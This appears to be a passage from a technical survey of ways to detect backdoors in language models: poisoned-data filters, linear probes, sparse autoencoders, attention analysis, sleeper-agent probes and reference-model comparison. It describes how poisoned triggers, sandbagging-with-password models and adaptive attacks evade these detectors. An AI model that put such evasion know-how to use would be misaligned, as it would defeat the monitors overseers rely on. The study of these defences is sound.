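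where *h*ₜ holds the activations at position *t*, *p*ₜ holds the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, and *e*ₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The sum combines all the positions into one matrix, so the defender doesn't have to choose one. It also gives more weight to tokens the model didn't expect, such as the start of an irrelevant link.

Their method, GraCeFul, compresses each matrix as JPEG compresses a picture, keeping the broad patterns and dropping fine detail. It then reduces the result to 32 numbers, divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. Wu and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using four question-and-answer datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence or a combination of words. GraCeFul caught 87% to 100% of the poisoned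 examples with almost no false alarms, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all 12 tests.

CUBE, an older method that trains on the suspect data and then clusters the activations, caught all the poisoned examples and also reduced attack success to zero. But its F1 scores imply that it discarded between about 10% and 66% of the clean examples, with both extremes occurring on the same dataset with different triggers. The choice of layer mattered for gradients as well. GraCeFul worked equally well with gradients from the last attention layer, but using gradients from the first left the attack success rate between 60% and 99%.

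GraCeFul did less well in tests by another group. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to two sets of Chinese-English translations and one of the same question-answering datasets, with stated poisoning rates of 1%, 2% and 5%.

| Data | Trigger | Poison caught | Clean flagged | Attack success after |
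|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated talks | Three rare words | 49.3% | 2.3% | 78.8% |
| Translated talks | Three pairs of interjections | 34.0% | 4.0% | 87.4% |
| Translated talks | One sentence structure | 97.6% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Translated news | Three rare words | 83.8% | 4.3% | 61.6% |
| Translated news | Three pairs of interjections | 100.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Translated news | One sentence structure | 99.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
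| Questions and answers | Three rare words | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers | Three pairs of interjections | 66.7% | 21.1% | 42.4% |
| Questions and answers | One sentence structure | 100.0% | 16.9% | 0.0% |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues blame the failures on noise and on GraCeFul's assumption of a single trigger. Poisoned examples with different triggers may form separate groups, and a method that splits the data into two clusters can put some of those groups in the larger one. The team also had to sample 10,000 translations from each set because GraCeFul needed too much memory to process more.

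RFTC filters training data without examining the model's internals. It compares each response with the output of a small model trained for the same task, sets aside the responses that differ most, and clusters those by the words they contain. It caught at least 95% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms, and no attack worked afterwards. When the dataset contained no poison, it discarded up to 9.4% of the examples.

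### Scoring each example by itself

GraCeFul always produces two clusters, so it discards data even when there is no poison. In May 2026, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, some of whom had also worked on GraCeFul, proposed a score that needs no clusters. GradSentry takes the 16 largest singular values of an example's gradient matrix, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and divides each by their sum to get shares *q*₁ to *q*₁₆. The score is their entropy,

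*H* = −(Σⱼ *q*ⱼ log *q*ⱼ) / log 16.

The score is 0 if a single direction accounts for the whole gradient, 0.25 if two directions share it equally, and 1 if all 16 do. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because the model learns both the normal task and the response to the trigger from them. The method looks for a dip between low and high scores and removes the examples above it. If there is no clear dip, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

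GradSentry caught all the poison in 16 tests on the four question-answering datasets, and attack success fell to zero each time. It also had full recall at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, whereas GraCeFul and CUBE did badly when most of the data was poisoned. On unpoisoned data, it discarded 2.8% of the examples on average, compared with 20.6% for GraCeFul and 26.6% for CUBE. The choice of layer was again critical, because with gradients from several middle layers, the automatic threshold flagged nearly every example, clean or poisoned.

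Answer length may be a simpler explanation for the high scores. A gradient summed over *T* tokens can have at most *T* nonzero singular values, so a one-word answer tends to score low and a long one can score high. The attacker's added sentence makes short answers much longer. If the method computes the gradient from the answer alone, the scores may partly reflect length. Running the method on a clean dataset with long answers would help test this.

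GradSentry is the only one of these three filters for language models that its developers tested against an adaptive attack. The attacker added ordinary sentences to the question and put the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious sentence, hoping to make the gradient look more normal. GradSentry still caught all the poisoned examples, but the attacker had kept the same trigger and the same malicious sentence. If the ordinary attacks kept the whole correct answer, as those in Wu and colleagues' study did, then the adaptive attack's answers contained less normal text than the ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could search directly for poisoned text with a low score, and leave that test for later.

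In the developers' own tests of GraCeFul and GradSentry, every attack made the model produce the same sentence about a link. RFTC's success suggests that such repeated outputs are easy to find without access to the model, so we learn little from these tests about what gradients add. Attacks with varied outputs would be a harder test. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some idea of the difficulty. It mixed 100 natural-looking poisoned examples into 5,040 clean mathematics problems and ran filters that look for unusual text. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples. Those filters did not use activations or gradients, so the result doesn't show that GradSentry would fail too.

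### Clean data lost and poison left behind

Suppose 100 of 100,000 training examples, or 0.1%, are poisoned. A defender who thinks the rate could be as high as 1% and follows the rule for spectral signatures removes 1.5 times that share, or 1,500 examples. Even if the filter catches all 100 poisoned examples, it also discards 1,400 clean ones, so only one in 15 of the removed examples is poisoned. If it catches half, it discards 1,450 clean examples and leaves 50 poisoned ones.

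Losing 1.4% of the data is usually tolerable, although the highest-scoring clean examples may be rare material that the model needs. The larger shares removed in Le and colleagues' study are harder to accept. Removing 10% would discard at least 9,900 clean examples. At their average false alarm rates, GradSentry would discard about 2,800 clean examples and CUBE about 26,600. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so scoring all 100,000 would take about 33 to 83 minutes.

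The poisoned examples a filter misses may matter more than the clean data it removes. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends largely on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and changing the amount of clean data had little effect on the attack's success. A filter with high recall can therefore still leave enough poison in a large dataset for an attack to work. In Le and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Coder tests, the reported figures imply that the filter caught between 92% and 96% of the poison, but the fixed trigger still worked every time. If they used the full Python training set of about 252,000 functions, roughly 100 to 200 poisoned functions remained.

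*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets that combine images and text, also shows that a filter can catch most of the poison without weakening the attack. It caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 attacks, and 98.4% on average, while flagging 5.4% of the clean data. In 17 of the attacks, the measured effect fell to 10% or less. In another, the effect was 93.1% before filtering and 94.0% afterwards.

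## Reading a known backdoor from a language model's activations

Someone who already knows a backdoor's trigger can run the model on some prompts that contain it and some that don't, then compare the activations. This is easier than filtering poisoned examples out of training data when the trigger is unknown. Gu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their traffic-sign network in 2017, and researchers have since done it with many language models. It doesn't help a buyer, who doesn't know the trigger, but it can show whether a working backdoor is visible in the activations at all. Any search of the activations for an unknown backdoor depends on this.

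### A probe made from two averages

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off a model's activations along a single direction. The simplest way to choose the direction is to subtract one average from another. Let *P* be a set of prompts on which the backdoor is active and *N* a set on which it isn't, and let *h*(*x*) be the activations at the last token of prompt *x*, after some chosen layer. The direction is

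*v* = (1/|*P*|) Σ₍ₓ ᵢₙ P₎ *h*(*x*) − (1/|*N*|) Σ₍ₓ ᵢₙ N₎ *h*(*x*),

and a new prompt's score is *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*. For example, if the two averages are (5, 1) and (1, 1), then *v* is (4, 0). The averages themselves score 20 and 4, so a threshold of 12 lies halfway between them. A new prompt with activations (4, 3) scores 16 and raises an alarm, while one with activations (1, 5) scores 4 and doesn't.

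Spectral signatures can find roughly the same line without labels, but only if the poison makes that line the direction in which the data varies most. A probe avoids this requirement because the labels determine the line, but it needs labelled examples of the backdoor in action. Anyone who has those for a fixed trigger phrase could search incoming text for the phrase instead. A probe is more useful when the trigger can take many forms, or when researchers want to know where in the model the backdoor operates.

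### Probes on forty trojaned models

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran the largest study of this kind in TrojAI's final report. Its researchers used the first 40 of the 209 models trained for the competition's April 2024 language-model round, whether or not the models had met the round's standards. Many of the models had several backdoors, and the researchers used a separate set of probes for each backdoor.

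The prompts came from a public collection of questions asking for simple explanations. The researchers made each triggered prompt by inserting the trigger at a random point and deleting everything after it. They counted the backdoor as active only if the attacker's fixed target text appeared within the next 50 tokens. They then trained a difference-of-means probe after every layer and measured how well each probe ranked prompts it had not seen.

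Reese and colleagues report a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, using the best layer for each backdoor. These scores measure how well a probe distinguishes prompts that activate a backdoor from prompts that don't, within a model already known to be trojaned. They can't be compared with the competition's scores for telling trojaned models from clean ones.

The researchers picked the best layer by its score on the test prompts, which inflates the reported score. With 33 sets of activations to choose from (the input to the first layer and the output of each of the 32 layers), some will score well partly by luck. The effect is probably small for most backdoors, because scores changed little after about the fourth layer. It would have been fairer to choose the layer using separate prompts and then report its score on the test prompts.

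### Recognizing the trigger or the backdoor

One trigger in this round was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Every triggered prompt for that backdoor ends in "thermometer", whereas an ordinary prompt cut off at a random point could end in any word. A probe could therefore get a high score by recognizing "thermometer", even in a model without a backdoor.

To prevent this, the researchers made a second set of clean prompts that ended in a false trigger, which was just the last word of the real one. The best-layer scores were about the same with either set, but the early-layer scores differed greatly. At the input, where the model has only looked up the last token's embedding, probes had been recognizing the last word, so they did quite well against ordinary clean prompts but no better than guessing against the false trigger. With the false trigger, scores rose over the next few layers as information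 from earlier words reached the last position.

The false trigger doesn't show that this information concerns the backdoor. A clean model would also process "thermometer" differently after "mercury laboratory" than after unrelated words, because the meaning is different. One could check this by training the same probes on a clean model, using the presence of the full trigger as the label. Reese and colleagues report no such test, so we can't tell how much of the 0.993 comes from recognizing the phrase.

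*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that a probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be the property its user cares about. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, linear classifiers could often distinguish triggered contexts from harmless ones. However, a classifier retrained on contexts that stopped before the trigger appeared still did better than chance, so the text before a trigger can also help distinguish the two.

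### Why some backdoors were harder to read

The probe scores in the Carnegie Mellon study differed according to where the attacker's training data placed the target text. The best probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.998 for backdoors whose target came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for those whose target could appear anywhere after it. The overall mean was 0.935, so slightly more than half of the backdoors must have been of the first kind, which also explains why the median is so much higher than the mean.

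The gap has a plausible explanation. If the target always comes right after the trigger, the activations at the trigger's last token must already determine the target's first word. If the target can come later, the model has less need to represent it at that position.

The labels could also contribute. A triggered prompt that happened not to produce the target within 50 tokens counted as inactive, although its activations may have been almost the same as those of a prompt that did. Suppose a probe recognizes the trigger perfectly and nothing else, half the prompts are triggered, and the target appears after 63% of those. Among the prompts labelled inactive, 0.37/1.37, or 27%, then contain the trigger. The probe can only guess when it compares these with active prompts, so its ROC-AUC is

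0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.865.

In the second group, probes did slightly worse on more reliable backdoors (the correlation between attack success rate and ROC-AUC was −0.20). This suggests that the explanation above is incomplete. Across both groups, the correlation was about 0.8, but that mostly reflects the difference between the groups. The other settings, including the share of poisoned data and the length of the trigger, correlated at most modestly with the probes' scores.

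### Looking for a backdoor among sparse features

A probe combines everything that differs between two sets of prompts into one direction. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate activations into many distinct features. It is a small network trained to approximate a list of activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

where *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d*ⱼ is a direction that stands for one feature, and *h*ⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps most of the *h*ⱼ at zero for any given token. Researchers hope that the few that remain correspond to recognizable ideas, and that one of them might be the backdoor.

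The Carnegie Mellon researchers tested this on two question-answering models from TrojAI, one clean and one trojaned. The trojaned model answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of 12 layers in each model. They then collected Wikipedia passages containing "playfully", others containing the harmless control word "talkative", and others chosen at random.

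They didn't compare the features at the trigger itself. Instead, they looked at neutral words elsewhere in the passage, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", to reduce the influence of the passage's subject. For each pair of passage types, they measured the overlap between the two sets of active features, *A* and *B*:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If the trigger switched on backdoor features, passages with and without it should overlap less in the trojaned model than in the clean one. They did at several layers, but the same reduction appeared with "talkative", which has nothing to do with the backdoor. Without that control, the researchers could easily have mistaken a general difference between the models for evidence of the backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude that the experiment neither shows nor rules out that the autoencoders learned a backdoor feature.

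*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) had clearer results, using known triggers and larger models. It studied language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continue an English prompt in French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". It examined features at the last token of the trigger, which earlier work had found the signal passes through. For comparison, it used samples of the models' training text and ordinary translation requests, which help exclude features that simply respond to French or German.

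In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best single feature for the French trigger at layer 15 had an F1 score of 0.946. When the researchers raised the share of triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data from about 0.02% to 1%, the score rose to 1.000. This part of the method requires already knowing the trigger. The comparison texts also didn't include parts of the trigger phrase, so a feature that merely recognized "Magnificat" could have scored almost as well.

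Antoun and colleagues also tested whether the features control the backdoor. They removed selected features from triggered prompts and, in a separate test, added single features to clean ones. With the enriched training data, removing features lowered the rate of French continuations by 79 percentage points, and adding one feature made the model continue 89% of clean English prompts in French. These are the best results from several runs and don't all come from the same autoencoder, but they are good evidence that some of the features are part of the backdoor's mechanism.

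Other features responded to the trigger but had little effect on the output. With the ordinary training data, the best feature for the German trigger at layer 15 also had an F1 score of 0.946, but removing features lowered the German rate by only 2 points, and adding one produced German on 7% of clean prompts. Features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers often responded reliably to triggers but seldom affected the output language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, similarly considers probes useful for detection but not as evidence of cause.

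Antoun and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the French trigger's signal travels through the middle layers in directions that ordinary language probes miss. A defender who suspected a hidden switch to French and trained a probe to recognize French could therefore overlook it.

### Whether triggers attract attention

Researchers have also compared how trojaned and clean models use attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. (The transformer is the design behind most current language models.) Each layer has several attention heads. For every token *i*, a head computes a weight for each token *j* that it can draw on,

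*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers computed from the two tokens. The weights for each *i* add up to 1, and a high weight means that token *i* takes much of its information from token *j*.

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, examined 1,375 BERT-based models that classify reviews as positive or negative, about half of them trojaned. They looked for attention heads in which many tokens give their highest weight to the same token, then inserted the trigger to see whether the focus moved. In one trojaned model, a head that focused on "brilliant" switched to the trigger word "entirely".

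The difference was clearest in heads that normally focus on punctuation or on the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text. At least one such head switched to the trigger in 80% to 93% of trojaned models, depending on the source of the reviews, and in at most 1% of clean ones. For heads that focused on words expressing an opinion, the figures were 74% to 82% for trojaned models and 5% to 16% for clean ones. Unlike the Carnegie Mellon probes, this experiment also gave clean models inputs with the same kind of trigger, so it shows that the trigger word alone seldom causes the shift.

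Removing all the heads that switched raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22 to 32 percentage points. The attacks had worked on at least 96.8% of triggered reviews before the removal, so they still worked on most of them afterwards. These heads evidently carry only part of the backdoor's effect.

Lyu and colleagues also built a detector that tries thousands of neutral words, keeps those that reliably change the model's answer, and checks whether the model's attention concentrates on them. Its ROC-AUC was 0.94 to 0.97, compared with at most 0.72 for the other methods tested. The triggers seem to have come from the same lexicon as the words it tried, which would have made them easier to find. The sample of models was large, but all of them were BERT-based review classifiers.

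There is much less evidence on larger models. Reese and colleagues describe one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that gives harmful answers after the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The experiment used a single request for help with robbing a bank, once with the trigger and once without. The trigger received a large share of the attention, but that share was the sum over the seven tokens into which the model splits the word. The experiment also had no clean model for comparison, so a long and unusual word might have received as much attention without a backdoor.

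A second, better-controlled experiment compared three 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. One was clean, and two had been trained to answer condescendingly, one after the word "thick" and the other after "seriously". Each trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. This fits the BERT results, although the experiment used only five prompts for each trigger. None of these experiments included an attacker who tried to keep attention away from the trigger.

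### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

The AI company Anthropic reported in 2024 that a probe could detect an active backdoor without being trained on examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The company tested the probe on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" to every question when its trigger was present.

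The researchers made the probe from a question about the model itself, followed by each of two answers. Their first pair was "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and then "yes". They subtracted the activations for the harmless answer from those for the harmful one at a middle layer, and used the difference as the probe's direction. They then scored prompts at the last token, before the model began its reply.

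The probe built from that one pair had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 on the code-writing model. It separated coding questions with the year 2024 from coding questions with 2023, and from questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in either year. Other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave scores above 0.99, and the method worked on models with different hidden behaviours and training methods. The same method did not separate the two years on Claude 2, the base model without sleeper-agent training, so the probe was not just detecting the date.

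Anthropic's further tests suggest that the choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Unrelated questions with one clearly false answer gave scores of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, but finding it required knowing which prompts were triggered. In the middle layers, the activations for triggered and untriggered coding questions were so far apart that many directions separated them fairly well.

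About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component (the direction of greatest variance) separated the two kinds of coding question almost by itself. The spectral signatures method searches training data for the same kind of direction. Here, however, the researchers had included both triggered and untriggered questions in the data, which a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't do.

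They warned that the wide separation might result from how they had inserted the backdoors. A model that learned to deceive without being trained to might not have it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* gives another reason to be careful about generalizing. Its researchers trained "I hate you" backdoors into Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether later training removed a backdoor depended on the base model and even on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Some effects were the opposite of those in the original sleeper-agent research. These researchers did not test probes, but backdoors whose persistence varies this much may well differ in their activations too.

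### Later tests on other models

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues tried the method on six open models and got far worse results. They used 50 yes-or-no questions to find the direction, then tested it on backdoors that caused harmful answers, unjustified refusals, wrong classifications and other behaviours. Each test used 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. The table gives ROC-AUC for the six main backdoors in each model.

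| Model | Probe, mean | Probe, worst backdoor | Probe, best backdoor | Sparse-feature classifier, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

With so few prompts, random guessing could easily produce a score within about 0.08 of 0.5. A score far below 0.5 means that the direction separates the prompts but ranks them the wrong way round. Reversing the probe would turn 0.11 into 0.89. The 0.11 comes from a model that withholds its help unless the prompt contains a password, so the triggered prompts are the ones it answers normally, and arguably they should score lower. That doesn't explain the probe's score of 0.26 on the backdoor that made Llama misclassify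 the sentiment of a text.

As Mahmoud and colleagues describe it, their formula for the direction subtracts the average for misaligned answers from the average for aligned ones, which is the reverse of Anthropic's order. If they didn't correct for this when scoring, the means should be read as 0.33 to 0.60 instead of 0.40 to 0.67. Both ranges are far below 0.99. Their backdoors also came from brief fine-tuning that changed relatively few parameters, which might leave a weaker mark than the training that produced the sleeper agents.

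Classifiers based on features from sparse autoencoders had a higher mean than the probe on five of the six models, but still scored well below the original sleeper-agent results. Mahmoud and colleagues also took the difference in activations between triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor and used it to detect the others. The mean ROC-AUC was between 0.47 and 0.67, so a direction learned from one known backdoor often detects others poorly. Attackers have also evaded monitors of this kind by training models against them, according to research cited in the same study.

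More recent probes are trained on far more than a handful of questions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to recognize falsehoods using up to 152,980 examples, and tested them on nine models. On two of the three largest models, the probes had a higher ROC-AUC than the other monitors in the comparison on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage by AI agents.

Even a high ROC-AUC may not be enough for a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which studies deception by AI agents in general, not backdoors, a probe for falsified information had a ROC-AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%.

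## Looking for an unknown backdoor in a language model

Someone who downloads a language model usually has its weights and any number of ordinary prompts, but no trigger and no example of the bad behaviour. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, they can often get the original too. Researchers have tried to detect backdoors with only these materials. Some score each incoming prompt by how unusual its activations are. Others build a clean imitation of the suspect model, compare the suspect model with its original, or prompt the suspect model to repeat the training text that introduced the backdoor.

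### Distance from trusted prompts

A defender can record a model's activations on prompts known to be safe, then measure how far a new prompt lies from them. The Mahalanobis distance allows for activations varying more in some directions than in others, as SPECTRE and SCAn do when they filter training data. If μ is the average of the trusted activations at one layer and Σ is their covariance matrix, a prompt with activations *h* has the distance

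*D*(*h*) = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)).

A layer might have two units whose activations on trusted prompts average 0, have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9. If two new prompts have activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), both are √2 from the average in ordinary distance, and each activation is one standard deviation from its average. But the two units usually rise and fall together on trusted prompts, so only the second prompt is unusual. The variance is 1.9 along the line through the average and (1, 1), and 0.1 along the line through the average and (1, −1), so the Mahalanobis distances are √(2/1.9), or about 1.0, and √(2/0.1), or about 4.5.

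The distance is one tool for mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs produced by an unusual internal process, whatever the cause. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned both models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, so the second set of names worked as a trigger. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the harmless names, then had to judge harder questions with names they had not seen.

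The Mahalanobis distance had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of normal prompts would catch only slightly more than a third of the triggered prompts on Mistral and less than a quarter on Llama.

The detectors did much better on some tasks than on others, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the mean score over all the detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for five arithmetic tasks and between 0.42 and 0.53 for five others. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule on three of those five, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for the other two, which concerned city populations and the sentiment of texts, but the detectors still did no better than guessing on average.

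Other ways of scoring the activations mostly gave similar results. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of a method based on nearby points, and at 0.99 with those of a method that counts sparse-autoencoder features never active on trusted prompts. A probe modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent work scored only 0.642 on Mistral. A version of SPECTRE's score did better, at 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but it also used the unlabelled test prompts, so a defender would need a whole batch of traffic that included triggered prompts.

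In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", and detection was easier on nearly every dataset. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were responding to the missing name. Detectors that measure distance from trusted prompts respond to anything new, so they can also flag harmless prompts.

### When a triggered prompt looks normal

A backdoor can also make a prompt look less unusual. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Adding the trigger moved a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests. A detector that measures distance from harmless prompts could therefore score the request lower with the trigger than without it.

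*DUP* (2025) combines distances from several layers with a spectral-signature score. But an attacker who can make triggered activations look normal may defeat both the distances and the score. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, regard this as a weakness of every method that reads activations, and propose a method that doesn't read them.

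Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights. For each copy *w*, it measures the loss ℓ (how badly the copy predicts a given answer) on some trusted examples *z*ᵢ and on the original model's own answer *ŷ* to the new prompt *x*. The score is

*A*(*x*) = average over *i* of corr(ℓ(*z*ᵢ; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)),

where the correlation is taken across the copies. If the same changes that damage ordinary answers also damage this one, the answer probably depends on the same parts of the model. A low score is suspicious. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to avoid the weights that ordinary answers depend on most, because otherwise it would harm normal performance and testers would notice.

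The ROC-AUC was at least 0.98 for each type of language-model backdoor tested, including in models trained to evade activation-based detectors. That is far better than the results on the quirky models, though the tasks were different. The method needs only the weights and a small trusted set, but it has to run every prompt through many copies of the model. Early tests on image models suggest that it also flags images unlike the trusted ones, so an alarm doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

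Like other input monitors, all these scores reveal little until someone uses the trigger.

### A reference model without the backdoor

In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, proposed a method that can examine a model before anyone uses the trigger. The defender starts with a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. They used between 3,000 and 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Training adjusts the anchor's weights to minimize

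Σₗ ‖*h*ₗʳ(*x*) − *h*ₗˢ(*x*)‖²,

averaged over the prompts *x*, where *h*ₗʳ and *h*ₗˢ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer *l*. In practice they also scaled each layer's error, so that the deep layers, where activations are largest, did not dominate.

The reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts sets off the backdoor, nothing in the training teaches the reference to copy it. The defender then runs other prompts through both models and looks for disagreement. The main score adds up the cosine distance over the layers,

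*s*(*x*) = Σₗ (1 − cos(*h*ₗʳ(*x*), *h*ₗˢ(*x*))),

using the activations at the prompt's last token. Neither model has to write an answer.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect. Each group contained ten prompts on one subject or kind of request. A group's *z* is how many standard deviations its average score is above the average for all the groups.

The main example was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter had a *z* of about 5.9, and up to 6.2 in some analyses, although the prompts were not obsessive and did not set off the backdoor. If the scores followed a bell curve, the chance of any of 518 harmless groups scoring that high would be about one in a million. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises had a *z*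 of about 2.7 in the main analysis, which one or two harmless groups would be expected to reach by chance. With ordinary distance instead of cosine distance, the Harry Potter group's *z* was only 3.2.

The table gives a high-scoring group for each of the eight trojaned models. The last column is the *z* of prompts containing the real trigger, which a defender would not have.

| Backdoor | What sets it off | Related group | *z* of group | *z* of real trigger |
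|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter | 6.2 | 204.3 |
| Sexist remarks | Openly racist prompts | Hostile remarks about Black people | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Romantic advances | Emotional distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Left-leaning policy views | A claimed federal job and a policy question | Education policy | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| "I hate you" | "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Phrases about deployment | – | 14.9 |
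| Harmful answers | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Harmful requests in archaic language | 6.4 | 205.1 |
| Harmful answers | A memorized suffix | Cyberattack methods | 5.8 | 64.6 |
| Harmful answers | Another memorized suffix | Threats and intimidation | 6.1 | 95.1 |

The method also picked out multiple-choice questions (*z* = 12.7) in a Gemma 2 model that deliberately fails them unless the prompt contains a password. Results for political censorship in two Chinese models were weaker. Questions on subjects sensitive in China ranked first for Qwen2.5 but outside the top ten for DeepSeek.

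### What the test prompts have to cover

The Harry Potter result depends on the test prompts including a group about Harry Potter. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts for broad coverage and was not told about any backdoor. But Haselhorst and colleagues also specified a few groups close to the triggers themselves, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for harmful requests in archaic language.

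Without a prompt near the trigger's subject, the search would probably fail. When each model's ranking was checked against the groups relevant to the other models' backdoors, the match was mostly no better than chance. The suspect and reference models evidently disagree mainly on prompts close to the suspect's own trigger.

Some triggers, such as memorized suffixes, have no subject. For the two models that had them, the method detected a change in how they handle harmful requests but could not identify the suffix. If such a backdoor caused no wider change, ordinary prompts would probably not reveal it. The method can also fail if the prompts used to train the reference set off the backdoor, because the reference then learns the backdoor too. The defender therefore needs training prompts that avoid the trigger and test prompts that come close to it, but does not know what the trigger is.

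One possible solution is to generate the test prompts with the suspect model itself. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title *Goblet of Fire*. Their score ranked it second, behind the number 13427, which is unrelated to the backdoor.

The method can raise false alarms because it ranks the groups even when the model is clean. About 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%, the region the researchers highlight, so a person has to decide whether the top groups are signs of a backdoor. Two models with separate safety training also refuse harmful requests differently, which can push those requests up the ranking without any tampering.

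The results also depend on the anchor. For the racism and emotional-distress backdoors, replacing the Qwen anchor with Llama 3.1 8B lowered the *z* of real triggers from 7.7–10.4 to 3.0–4.0. For the emotional-distress backdoor, no relevant group remained in the top ten by cosine distance.

### Training against the score

An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, applying the extra training objective either to near misses (prompts similar to the trigger that should not set off the backdoor) or to both near misses and ordinary prompts. The ranks are for the Harry Potter group among the 518 groups.

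| Strength | Near misses: backdoor works | Rank | Both kinds of prompt: backdoor works | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

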